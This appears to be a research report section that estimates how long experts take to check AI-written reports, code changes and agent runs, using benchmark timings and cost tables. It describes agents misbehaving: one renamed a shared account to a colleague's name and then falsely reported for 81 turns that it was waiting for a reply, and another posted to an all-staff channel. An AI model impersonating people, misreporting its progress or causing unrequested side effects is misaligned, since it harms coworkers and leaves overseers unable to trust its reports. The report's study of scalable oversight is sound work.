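The work took over 400 expert-hours for 944 sentences from 20 reports, or at least 20 hours a report. The unaided round accounted for 65.5% of the expert time on the test reports. If that share held for all 20, the unaided round took about 13 hours a report, or 17 minutes a sentence. On the same assumption, each sentence that still needed work took about 9 minutes in the first audit and 5 minutes in each of the next two. The audits started from labels the experts had already made, so together they took only about half as long as the unaided round (34.5 ÷ 65.5 = 53%).

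### Books and journal articles

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short sections of a book, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step by reading only its input text, so most training labels didn't require anyone to read a whole book. Errors can build up from step to step, however, and for the final evaluation two people read each of 40 complete books. A 100,000-word novel takes 6.7 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 80 such readings would take about 530 hours, excluding the time spent judging summaries.

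In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying for reading time by hiring people who had already read the books. Labelling 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 recent books cost $5,200, or $200 a book and $1.65 a claim. Paying for 6.7 hours of reading at an assumed $20 an hour would have added about $134 a book. This approach works for popular novels, but evaluators are unlikely to have already read the sources behind a newly generated report.

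Peer review is a useful comparison from outside AI. In the *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), a survey by the reviewing platform Publons, the median researcher estimated spending five hours on a journal review. That is less than half the time Huang and colleagues' specialists spent on a report, although a journal reviewer covers the whole paper. Reviewers mostly assess whether the methods support the conclusions, and they take much of the data and most of the citations on trust.

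### Why longer documents take more time

Checking a claim often takes more than reading the source it cites, because the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Other claims have no citation because the writer combined several papers. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that a difficult statement can take hours to settle. At 17 minutes each, 300 statements would take 85 hours. That is probably an overestimate for a whole report, because the 17-minute figure comes from specialists checking sentences that Huang and colleagues had picked as important or likely to be wrong.

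Claims about books are also hard to check, even though all the evidence is in one place. Most of the false claims in the *FABLES* summaries were about events or a character's state, and disproving them generally took indirect reasoning about the story, which a reader can't do by searching for a phrase.

To notice an omission, such as a market study leaving out the main competitor, a reader has to know the subject and read the whole document. Hwang and colleagues checked for omissions with one question, which asked whether the report covered everything the expert had expected. An expert can answer it in seconds after reading the report, but one who doesn't know the latest work in the field won't notice that the report leaves it out.

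Annotators in the *DeepFact* pilot stayed focused for the first several claims but did worse as a session went on. Huang and colleagues responded with software that let people save their place and return later. Shorter sessions should improve accuracy, but they spread the work over more days, and readers have to recall the context after each break.

Long reports are also more likely to cover topics outside one reader's expertise. In the pilot, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval (having a model look up documents before it answers), and a retrieval specialist had the same trouble with a report about reinforcement learning. Adding a second reader from a neighbouring field raised agreement without making the labels more accurate, because the second reader often deferred to the first. High agreement on long technical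 documents is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

### What sampling saves and what it misses

Experts can save time by checking only some of the statements. At 17 minutes each, checking 40 out of 300 takes about 11 hours instead of 85. This works well for estimating an average. If 27% of a report's statements were unsupported, a random sample of 40 would usually give an estimate within 14 percentage points of the true rate. Pooling such samples from 20 reports would narrow that to about three points, plus some extra uncertainty because reports differ.

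After setting aside the planted errors, Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the sentences in their test set were unsupported. The error rate for whole reports is probably lower, because they chose important and risky sentences. This selection helps a reader find serious mistakes but biases the average, so a developer who wants to estimate the proxy–gold gap should also check some sentences at random.

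A sample of statements can miss rare mistakes, just as a sample of outputs can. If only one of the 300 statements is disastrous, a random 40 will include it just 13% of the time, and the specialist might accept it even then. Random sampling is worse at finding contradictions. Someone who reads a random quarter of the passages will see both halves of a given contradiction about 6% of the time (¼ × ¼). Omissions are the hardest to find, because no sample of a report's statements will show what the report left out.

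Experts can also save time by reviewing only some of the cases in which a machine disagrees with the existing label. When Huang and colleagues replayed their data this way, auditing a random quarter of the disagreements in each round raised accuracy to 76.2% after three rounds. Auditing three-quarters raised it to 89.5%, and auditing all of them raised it to 90.9%, so the last quarter added only 1.4 percentage points.

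### The review ratio for documents

The times below are for one reader and one document, except the GDPval figure, which is for comparing at least two pieces of work.

| Work judged | Time | How far the reader checked |
|---|---|---|
| Research report, ranked by preference (Hwang and colleagues) | 16 minutes | Read the report |
| Professional work product (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes | Compared with a rival version, using the reference files |
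| Journal article (Publons survey) | 5 hours, self-reported | Assessed methods and conclusions |
| Research report, claims verified (Huang and colleagues) | 13 hours | Checked about 47 sentences against the literature |

Only GDPval both timed the reviewing and estimated how long people took to produce the same work, so its range of 0.19 to 0.27 is the best available for the ratio of one reader's reviewing time to production time. Many of its tasks called for spreadsheets, slides or design files, so the range doesn't cover documents alone. The studies of research reports didn't time anyone writing a comparable report by hand. If a specialist would need 40 hours to write one, as in the earlier worked example, the ratio is less than 0.01 for ranking by preference, 0.33 for verifying about 47 sentences, and about 2.1 for verifying 300 at the same pace.

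Those ratios differ more than two-hundredfold for the same report, so a review ratio means little without a stated standard of checking. The four hours per reader in the worked example would be enough to read the report carefully and trace a few claims, but not to verify it. These studies could support either the view that expert checking will stay cheap or the view that it will become the bottleneck, depending on the kind of checking.

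None of these studies timed experts on short and long documents of the same type while holding them to the same standard. OpenAI may already have much of the data. GDPval's software logged review times for tasks that took people from half an hour to 100 hours, but Patwardhan and colleagues report only an average review time, even though they break down the models' win rates by task length. Breaking down review times the same way would show whether the ratio of review time to task time stays near 0.2 for the longest work or rises. An experiment would also have to measure accuracy, for example by planting errors in reports of 5, 20 and 60 pages and recording both the hours spent and the share of errors caught. Otherwise, a steady ratio could mean that readers of the longest reports were missing more errors.

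## How long experts take to review large code changes

Code reviewers can run the work as well as read it, unlike reviewers of reports. Software projects usually handle changes as pull requests, in which a developer proposes a set of edits, often across several files, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project's code) accepts them or sends them back. Engineers have timed code reading since the 1970s, but most recent studies of AI-written changes record only the reviewer's verdict, not how long the review took. Estimates of review time for a large change therefore have to combine old reading speeds with newer evidence about what reviewers look for.

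### What a reviewer checks beyond the tests

Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They miss faults that appear only on other inputs, and they can't show whether the next developer will understand the code.

A reviewer first has to work out what the change is for, often from a request of a few sentences, and then trace its effects. A function edited in one file may be used in a dozen others that the list of edits doesn't show. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark, includes tasks where the request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, so a thorough fix repairs both. Someone who reads only the changed lines won't notice that the second repair is missing, because it belongs in code the author never touched.

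Finally, the reviewer has to decide whether the project should accept the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asked models to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The program printed the same text either way, so a test of its output would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the lines of these warnings would go to two different places. The maintainer who wrote the marking criteria made this a reason to reject the change.

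### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem description and the code, and succeeds if its patch (the edits it proposes) passes hidden tests. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

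The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them where each patch came from. They couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet than usual.

Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some rejected patches had bad style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the original problem.

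To make its adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The patches were old, so some rejections may reflect changed standards. But the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. A spot check that collects a single yes or no from one maintainer will therefore be noisy. Including some human-written changes in the sample, as METR did, gives an estimate of that noise.

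These patches were also very small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, which takes a few minutes to read, so maintainers probably spent most of their time understanding the problem and the surrounding code. METR had each maintainer record how long a review took and estimate how long it would take to write a proper patch from scratch. The review ratio could be calculated from these two times, but METR published neither. In an earlier study, METR (2025) had its own staff judge agents' work on 18 harder tasks, for which the human-written patches averaged over 500 lines.

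Maintainers in the 2026 study often judged several models' patches for the same problem, in separate rounds. METR found no sign that having already seen a problem made them stricter or more lenient. That supports reusing reviewers to save time, as some studies of research reports did.

### Reviewing the tests

For a coding model, the proxy is usually a test suite, which experts may also need to review. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

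They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. Those make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and all had already passed the 2024 review. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the descriptions left out.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

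The three campaigns total at least 7,355 individual reviews (1,699 × 3 + 138 × 6 + 286 × 5). OpenAI doesn't report how long they took. At an assumed half hour each, they would take about 3,700 hours and cost about $370,000 at $100 an hour. A developer can reuse a repaired test suite many times, which makes the cost easier to justify than that of reviewing a single batch of outputs. But 82 flawed problems each got past three reviewers.

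### Writing the criteria before the code arrives

FrontierCode tries to capture maintainers' judgement in advance. Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent, worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write 150 tasks with acceptance criteria. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Some criteria are tests or limits on how much code the solution may change, and a language model judges the more subjective ones, such as readability.

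Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare, not counting any time spent reviewing models' work for a spot check. The maintainer had to write a deliberately wrong solution that might still pass, a valid but unusual one that might wrongly fail, and four more intended to earn a range of scores from 0 to 100%. The work also included several rounds of review with other engineers and Cognition's researchers.

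For 150 tasks, this comes to at least 6,000 hours. Cognition runs each model five times per task at each reasoning setting, which gives 750 solutions per setting. If a maintainer needed an hour to judge one solution by hand, judging eight such batches would also take 6,000 hours. Training produces far more solutions than that, but spot-checking new kinds of work requires new criteria.

The second version of the benchmark has larger tasks. Its reference solutions touch 67% more files and change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition reports over 40 hours per task for both versions, but these figures are minimums, so they don't show whether the work grew with the size of the change. The closer review found problems in code that projects had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the version the project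 merged, and in one case an AI audit found a security hole in the merged code.

Grading took longest in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), where agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent has to write all the code, and the graders run it on a fresh machine and compare the results with the paper's. In OpenAI's preliminary trials, an expert took tens of hours to grade a single submission.

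Grading takes this long because the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 separate criteria, written with help from the papers' original authors. Starace and colleagues split the criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per criterion, an average paper, with 416 criteria, would take 104 hours to grade. The paper with the fewest criteria (69) would take about 17 hours and the one with the most (1,963) about 490. Graders probably work much faster, because many criteria refer to the same piece of code.

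For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours of grading at $100 an hour, or $1,200 a submission. Twelve hours allows under two minutes for each of 416 criteria and is well below the tens of hours seen in the trials. Their machine judge cost $66 a submission and agreed with human graders on about 83% of the criteria. Grading all 646 of their attempts by hand at the assumed rate would have taken about 7,750 hours and cost $775,000, compared with about $43,000 for the machine judge.

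These figures also give a rough ratio of review time to working time. Doctoral-level researchers spent up to 48 hours on their own attempts, so 12 hours of grading would be a ratio of 0.25 and 20 hours would be 0.42. The ratio could be higher, since the 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended. It could also be lower, because the best attempts on three papers averaged only 41.4% of the available marks after 48 hours, and finishing would have taken longer.

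### How fast people can read code

Formal research on code reading speed began at IBM. In *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), Michael Fagan described a process in which a team of about four people first studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, and then went through it together at about 150 lines an hour. At those speeds, a 2,000-line change would take each person about 29 hours, or about 117 person-hours in total.

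Later studies looked at individual reviewers. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used records from a training course in which programmers logged their time and mistakes. They found that 200 lines an hour or slower was an effective speed, but even then reviewers found only somewhat more than half of the defects. These programmers were reviewing their own code, so they already knew what it was for.

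Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) reports on about 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers who read more than roughly 300 to 500 lines an hour, or who continued for more than about 60 to 90 minutes, found fewer defects per line. Cohen's company sold code-review software, which is a potential conflict of interest. A more basic weakness is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some reviewers may have gone faster because the code was simple and had few defects.

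Reviewing 300 lines an hour is therefore fairly optimistic for careful work. At that speed, a 2,000-line change takes 6.7 hours, which costs $667 per reviewer at $100 an hour. It would also take five sittings of 90 minutes, so most reviewers would need at least two days.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

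The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

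The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests reviewers were already using most of the time they had for careful reading, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

The average developer's monthly output grew from 5,246 changed lines to 12,505. At 300 lines an hour, the time needed to read all of one developer's work would have risen from 17 hours a month to 42, or about a full working week. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

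He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. They point out that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

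AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged, after adjusting for size. This is waiting time, not hours of work, so it can't be used as a measure of reviewing time. The slowest reviews also took longer: for pull requests with a written human comment, the 90th-percentile time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

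*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracked 224 organisations that develop AI and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other pull requests. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them.

Automatic reviewers can also give maintainers more to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to help them understand pull requests, but the results did not show that this solves the problem of volume.

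A developer who collects expert labels on code should expect the same behaviour from tired or overloaded reviewers. An approval without a comment may mean that the expert found nothing wrong or barely looked. Asking for a written reason and logging reading time would help tell these apart.

### A port that nobody could read in time

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude, and the port took 11 days.

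At 300 lines an hour, reading the original code once would take about 1,800 hours and cost about $180,000 at $100 an hour. To finish within the 11 days, about 20 people would have had to read eight hours a day. The Rust version may differ in length, but at any plausible length it would be too long for one engineer to read in that time.

Confidence in a port like this has to come mostly from running it. Unlike new software, a port has an old program that shows what it should do. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they can run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Reviewers can investigate the failures and read the riskiest parts, such as code that manages memory directly. Machine-checked proofs can also replace some reading where someone can state precisely what the code must do.

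Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's engineers found this in SWE-Bench Pro, where low test coverage was among the problems they marked most often. Passing tests also don't show whether people can maintain the code, and poor maintainability was a common reason for rejection in METR's study. Reading a random 5% of the lines would take about 90 hours and give a fair idea of the general quality. As with long reports, though, it would usually miss faults that depend on two distant parts of the code.

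The table shows how long one person takes to read each amount of code once. The first speed is the pace of Fagan's meetings, and the last is the top of Cohen's range.

| Code to read | 150 lines an hour | 300 lines an hour | 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human patch in METR's 2026 study (17 lines) | 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Median pull request at He and colleagues' company, April 2026 (61 lines) | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
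| A 2,000-line change | 13 hours | 6.7 hours | 4 hours |
| One developer's average month, April 2026 (12,505 lines) | 83 hours | 42 hours | 25 hours |
| Bun's original code (535,000 lines) | 3,600 hours | 1,800 hours | 1,100 hours |

### How review time grows with the size of a change

Estimating review time from reading speed assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of lines, which is probably wrong for both the smallest and largest changes in the table. A 17-line patch surely takes longer than three minutes, because the reviewer has to understand the problem and the surrounding code. This fixed overhead is spread over more lines in larger changes, so the time per line should fall as changes grow.

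Very large changes may reverse that, because files, like the sections of a report, may need checking against one another. FrontierCode 2.0's solutions contain 67% more files, which would mean up to three times as many pairs to check. Most files in a well-organised program don't interact, so the real increase should be smaller.

Timing ordinary reviews wouldn't show how long experts need to check large code changes, because at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, approvals without comments could make those changes seem quick to check.

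If METR published the review and writing times from its 2026 study, readers could calculate the ratio of review time to writing time for small patches judged by people who know the code. For larger changes, researchers could run the same kind of planted-error experiment as for long reports. For example, 20 maintainers could each review four changes to their own project, of 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 lines. Each change could contain three planted defects, including at least one that reviewers can find only by comparing two files.

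At 300 lines an hour, each maintainer would need about 14 hours to read the changes. The total would be about 280 hours, at a cost of $28,000. With 60 planted defects at each size, the study could detect a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 30%, but probably not one from 60% to 50%. The maintainers should also estimate how long they would need to write each change themselves, to show whether the review ratio rises or falls as changes get larger.

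## How long experts take to label agent runs

When an agent works for hours, an expert may have to read its trajectory as well as judge its report or code change. The trajectory can contain hundreds of tool calls, screenshots and log entries. Several research groups have published labeling times for trajectories, which range from 15 minutes to more than three hours a run. Nearly all of those runs were short, so any estimate for a run of several hours depends on an assumption about how reading time grows with run length.

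### Why a run is harder to judge than its result

A run can go wrong early and still produce a result that looks finished. In one example from *AgentHorizon*, an agent was asked for a logo with a triangular accent. During the 115 recorded steps, it used a pentagon instead, then recoloured and exported the logo as requested. A hurried reviewer who saw a complete logo in the right format might pass it.

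The final screen often doesn't contain the deciding evidence. A machine judge given only the instruction and the last screenshot scored 49.1% on balanced accuracy. This measure averages the accuracy on successful and failed runs, so guessing scores 50%. When the judge was given the instruction and the log of actions, without screenshots, it still scored only 57.7%.

Agents can also cause damage that the result doesn't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The result would show that the agent had failed to copy the code, but you would need to read the log to learn that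 it had also changed an account in a shared system and never changed it back.

The cause of a failure may occur long before the failure becomes visible. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Those figures depend on the model's judgment, but the human labels in *LongRCA Bench* show a similar pattern. Half of its failed runs continued for at least 48 steps after the root cause, and 28.4% continued for more than 100. In one of them, an agent planning a trip treated nightly room prices as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different budget mistake but not the room price.

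To find the cause of a failure, an expert also has to consider what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The annotators had to follow each agent's reasoning and imagine how the rest of the run would have gone. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, they had to visit the websites themselves to check whether it was there.

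### AgentHorizon's ledger

*AgentHorizon*, published in October 2026, gives the most detailed account of how long experts take to label agent runs. It tests machine judges. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions, carried out both tasks on a computer and recorded their screens. The runs are therefore human demonstrations, although a reviewer reads them in the same form as an agent's trajectory. Matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair produces a failed run that looks like a successful one.

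| Stage | Hours per recording | Hours for 850 recordings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 4.00 | 3,400 | Making the data: writing tasks, doing them, recording them |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445 | Judging it |
| Mistake-category review | 0.25 | 212.5 | Judging it: how the recording fails the other instruction |
| Second-stage review | 1.20 | 1,020 | Judging it |
| Total | 7.15 | 6,077.5 | |

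Judging the data took 3.15 hours per recording, or 44% of the total hours, and the other 56% went to making it. The two longer review stages probably also included some work on the data, such as sending back unclear instructions, so 3.15 hours is best treated as an upper estimate for judging one run.

The vendor's original estimate was 1,960 hours, less than a third of the final total. *AgentHorizon* attributes the overrun to review passes that the vendor added during calibration. But annotation alone took 3,400 hours, so the estimate was also too low for annotation, unless it left out part of that work. Anyone planning a similar project should probably budget for several rounds of review from the start.

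The recordings average 11.7 minutes, so the reviewers spent about 16 minutes for every minute of recording. Because people performed the tasks, this is also a rough review ratio. It is far higher than GDPval's ratio of 0.27 for a single grader, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the annotators had designed the tasks and knew what to do before they started recording. Somebody new to a task would have needed much longer than 12 minutes.

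Of the stages in the ledger, the 0.25-hour stage comes closest to a single expert verdict. A reviewer took 15 minutes, slightly longer than watching the recording at normal speed, to check whether it failed the swapped instruction and classify the failure. This was an easy version of the job because the annotators had written the instructions to be incompatible, and the reviewers confirmed all 850 failures.

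Confirming success was much harder. The reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings (38%) as examples of success because they couldn't resolve doubts about whether the recording satisfied its own instruction. Professional annotators had made all of those recordings intending to succeed. A reviewer can fail a run on one clear point, but to pass it they have to be satisfied on every requirement and side effect.

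*MAADBench* assumes a rate of $20 an hour, at which reviewing one recording cost $63, and making and reviewing it cost $143. At $100 an hour, those costs would be $315 and $715, and the whole project would have cost about $608,000. Nobody measured how often two independent reviewers agreed, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown.

### What machine judges scored on the same runs

The researchers then gave the recordings to machine judges, most of which could open screenshots and search the logs. They called a run hard if three open models, each judging it eight times, were right in at most 18 of the 24 attempts.

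| Machine judge | Balanced accuracy, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, easier runs | Price per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 92.6% | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 86.3% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 94.6% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 91.2% | $0.11 |

At $20 an hour, a 15-minute human verdict costs $5, about 12 times the price of a GPT-5.5 verdict, and the full 3.15 hours of review cost $63, about 156 times the price. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the failed hard runs, but it also rejected 28% of the successful ones, so a developer who used it to select training examples would discard a lot of good work. GPT-5.5 dates from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

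The judges had the most trouble with side effects. GPT-5.5 identified the failure as a harmful side effect in only 24.1% of such cases across the whole benchmark, and no other judge in the main comparison exceeded 12.1%. In one run using the project tool Trello and the chat program Slack, the agent sent a message to an all-staff channel when it should have gone elsewhere, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run. Developers who use a machine judge for routine checks could therefore have their experts focus on messages, purchases, deletions and other actions that affect people or systems outside the task.

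### How long other labelling projects took

Reading time depends heavily on the question the reader has to answer. The slowest task was marking every error in a run. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging labeled 148 traces (logs of agent runs) and found 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace. The first reading took 30 minutes for a trace from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and 40 minutes for one from SWE-bench.

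Verification brought the totals to 110 minutes per GAIA trace and 120 per SWE-bench trace, which *MAADBench* averages to 115. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which reuses the traces, counts 117 from GAIA. The other 31 are from SWE-bench, so the weighted average is 112 minutes. *MAADBench* describes a five-person pipeline, but the team had four people, so some probably read the same trace more than once. Checking the labels took about 70% of the time.

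Finding only the decisive error was faster. Zhang and colleagues report that the three experts who labeled their Who&When collection spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, which comes to 27.5 minutes a run for all three combined.

*MAADBench* also incorrectly describes each expert as labelling every run. The experts divided the runs equally, so each run had one reader at first. All three then discussed the labels that a reader had marked uncertain, which made up 15% to 30% of each person's work. Finally, each expert checked another's labels.

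Annotators in *Counsel* took 20 to 30 minutes a run, but they only checked possible errors that machine judges had already flagged. Each annotator had more than ten years' experience in data science and language processing. They reviewed 1,131 flags on 225 runs, or about four minutes a flag, and judged a quarter of the flags to be wrong. Nobody looked for errors that the machine judges had missed, so developers can't use these times to estimate how long a full reading would take.

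Judging whether a run succeeded can also require reading all of it. The annotators for *OSReward* went through every screenshot, action and piece of recorded reasoning before giving a verdict. They failed any run whose answer the agent had not obtained or verified in its environment, even if the answer was correct. The project spent 800 hours on 1,019 final runs, or 47 minutes a run. That time includes three readings of each run, the review of split verdicts and a recheck of the hardest cases, so one reading took less than 16 minutes on average.

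In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, each expert spent 68 minutes per case comparing two sets of plans and code for evaluating an agent, rather than labeling agent runs. The instructions allotted only 15 to 20 minutes to reviewing the agent itself. Three experts judged each of the 40 cases, for a total of 204 minutes per case, with 45 to 60 allotted to reviewing the agent.

The table gives the total minutes across all readers. Run lengths are only roughly comparable, because one project may log a single click as a step while another logs a whole message as one.

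| Job | Length of run | Readers | Minutes per run | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All review of a recording (*AgentHorizon*) | Median 121 steps | Three review stages | 189 | $63 | $315 |
| One failure verdict (*AgentHorizon*) | Median 121 steps | One review stage | 15 | $5 | $25 |
| Every error marked (Deshpande and colleagues) | Mean 13 logged operations | Five passes | 115 | $38 | $192 |
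| Decisive error found (Zhang and colleagues) | Mean 22 steps | One, then a cross-check | 27.5 | $9 | $46 |
| Machine flags checked (*Counsel*) | Not stated | One | 20–30 | $7–10 | $33–50 |
| Success or failure (*OSReward*) | Up to 100 steps | Three, plus review of splits | 47 | $16 | $79 |
| Two evaluations compared (*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*) | Mean 145 events | Three | 204 | $68 | $340 |
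| Root cause found (*LongRCA Bench*) | Mean 156 steps | One or more | Not reported | – | – |

Dividing labeling time by run length gives about 8.6 minutes for each operation that Deshpande and colleagues logged, 1.2 minutes per step for Who&When, and seven seconds per step for the failure verdicts in *AgentHorizon*. These figures vary seventyfold, so no single estimate of minutes per step would be useful for planning.

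### What step labels cost compared with outcome labels

In the figures above, a carefully checked outcome label (a verdict on whether the run succeeded) took 47 minutes and a full set of step labels took 115 minutes, even though the runs with step labels were probably shorter. For the SWE-bench runs, *Counsel* points out that an experienced engineer would need about an hour to do the task, while annotators took about two hours to label the attempt. That is a review ratio of 2, so paying the engineer to do the task would have been cheaper.

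The gap widens if the buyer wants reliable labels. In *LongRCA Bench*, allowing a difference of five steps raises agreement between annotators from 40.3% to only 50.3%. If two people read every run and a third settled each disagreement, 100 runs would need about 260 readings. The organisers couldn't do this for the whole collection. About 72% of the runs in the main stage had a single completed annotation, and the organisers relied on a final quality check, which removed 60 of 1,200 runs.

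Annotators can agree on a label and still miss the real problem. Wang and colleagues ran a simple text search on the raw Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system had ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In most of those runs, the annotators had blamed one of the other agents. Giving annotators a list of crashes and error messages before they start reading might help them catch such failures.

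Outcome labels, which record only whether a run succeeded or failed, are cheaper but miss mistakes that don't change the outcome. *MAADBench* measured such mistakes in teams of agents solving escape-room puzzles. The software that generates the puzzles also generates the right answer for every action, so it can label each step without a human reader. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved.

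Automatic step labels of this kind cost almost nothing per run. *MAADBench* lists other ways to save expert time in its cost table. One project paid an average of $1.80 a run for a language model to assign the failure labels, with human checks on some runs. Another had experts write down the expected path once for each prompt and reused it for every run on that prompt, about eight on average. Generated puzzles and reusable paths both require somebody to know the right steps beforehand. Open-ended work, such as investigating why sales fell, may have many good paths, so an expert would have to judge each run separately.

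For a spot check, outcome labels are usually enough, because the developer wants to know whether the proxy's score for the whole run is right. Experts can then label steps only in the runs where they disagree with the proxy. With 100 runs and 15 disagreements, this would take 107 hours (78 for outcome labels and 29 for step labels), compared with 192 hours to label the steps in every run. The saving disappears if the developer trains the model on the proxy's scores for individual steps, because checking those scores requires expert step labels too.

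### Long runs are mostly missing

Few of the timed projects included long runs, partly because long runs are hard to label, so the published times mostly describe shorter runs. Zhang and colleagues tested Magentic-One, a hand-built system, on only 30 questions from GAIA because its long logs were too complex to annotate. Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters even though a model was reading them.

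The recordings in *AgentHorizon* have up to 358 steps but average under 12 minutes. The runs in *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) lasted longer. Sixteen models each attempted 100 web-search tasks, which took 1,037 hours in total, or 39 minutes a run. Machine evaluation took another 318 hours, or 12 minutes a run. People checked the verdicts on answers from 200 runs and, in a separate sample, 317 links between wrong answers and places in the log. The paper gives no reading time for any complete run.

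*LongRCA Bench* has the longest runs by average number of steps, but it doesn't report how many hours labelling took. Its 22 graduate students are most of the annotators whose backgrounds the labelling projects describe. The projects that reported times used people with experience in software, data science or AI agents, which suits runs about code and web search. Labelling a run in which an agent prepared a company's tax return would need an accountant, who might read the financial steps faster and the technical log more slowly.

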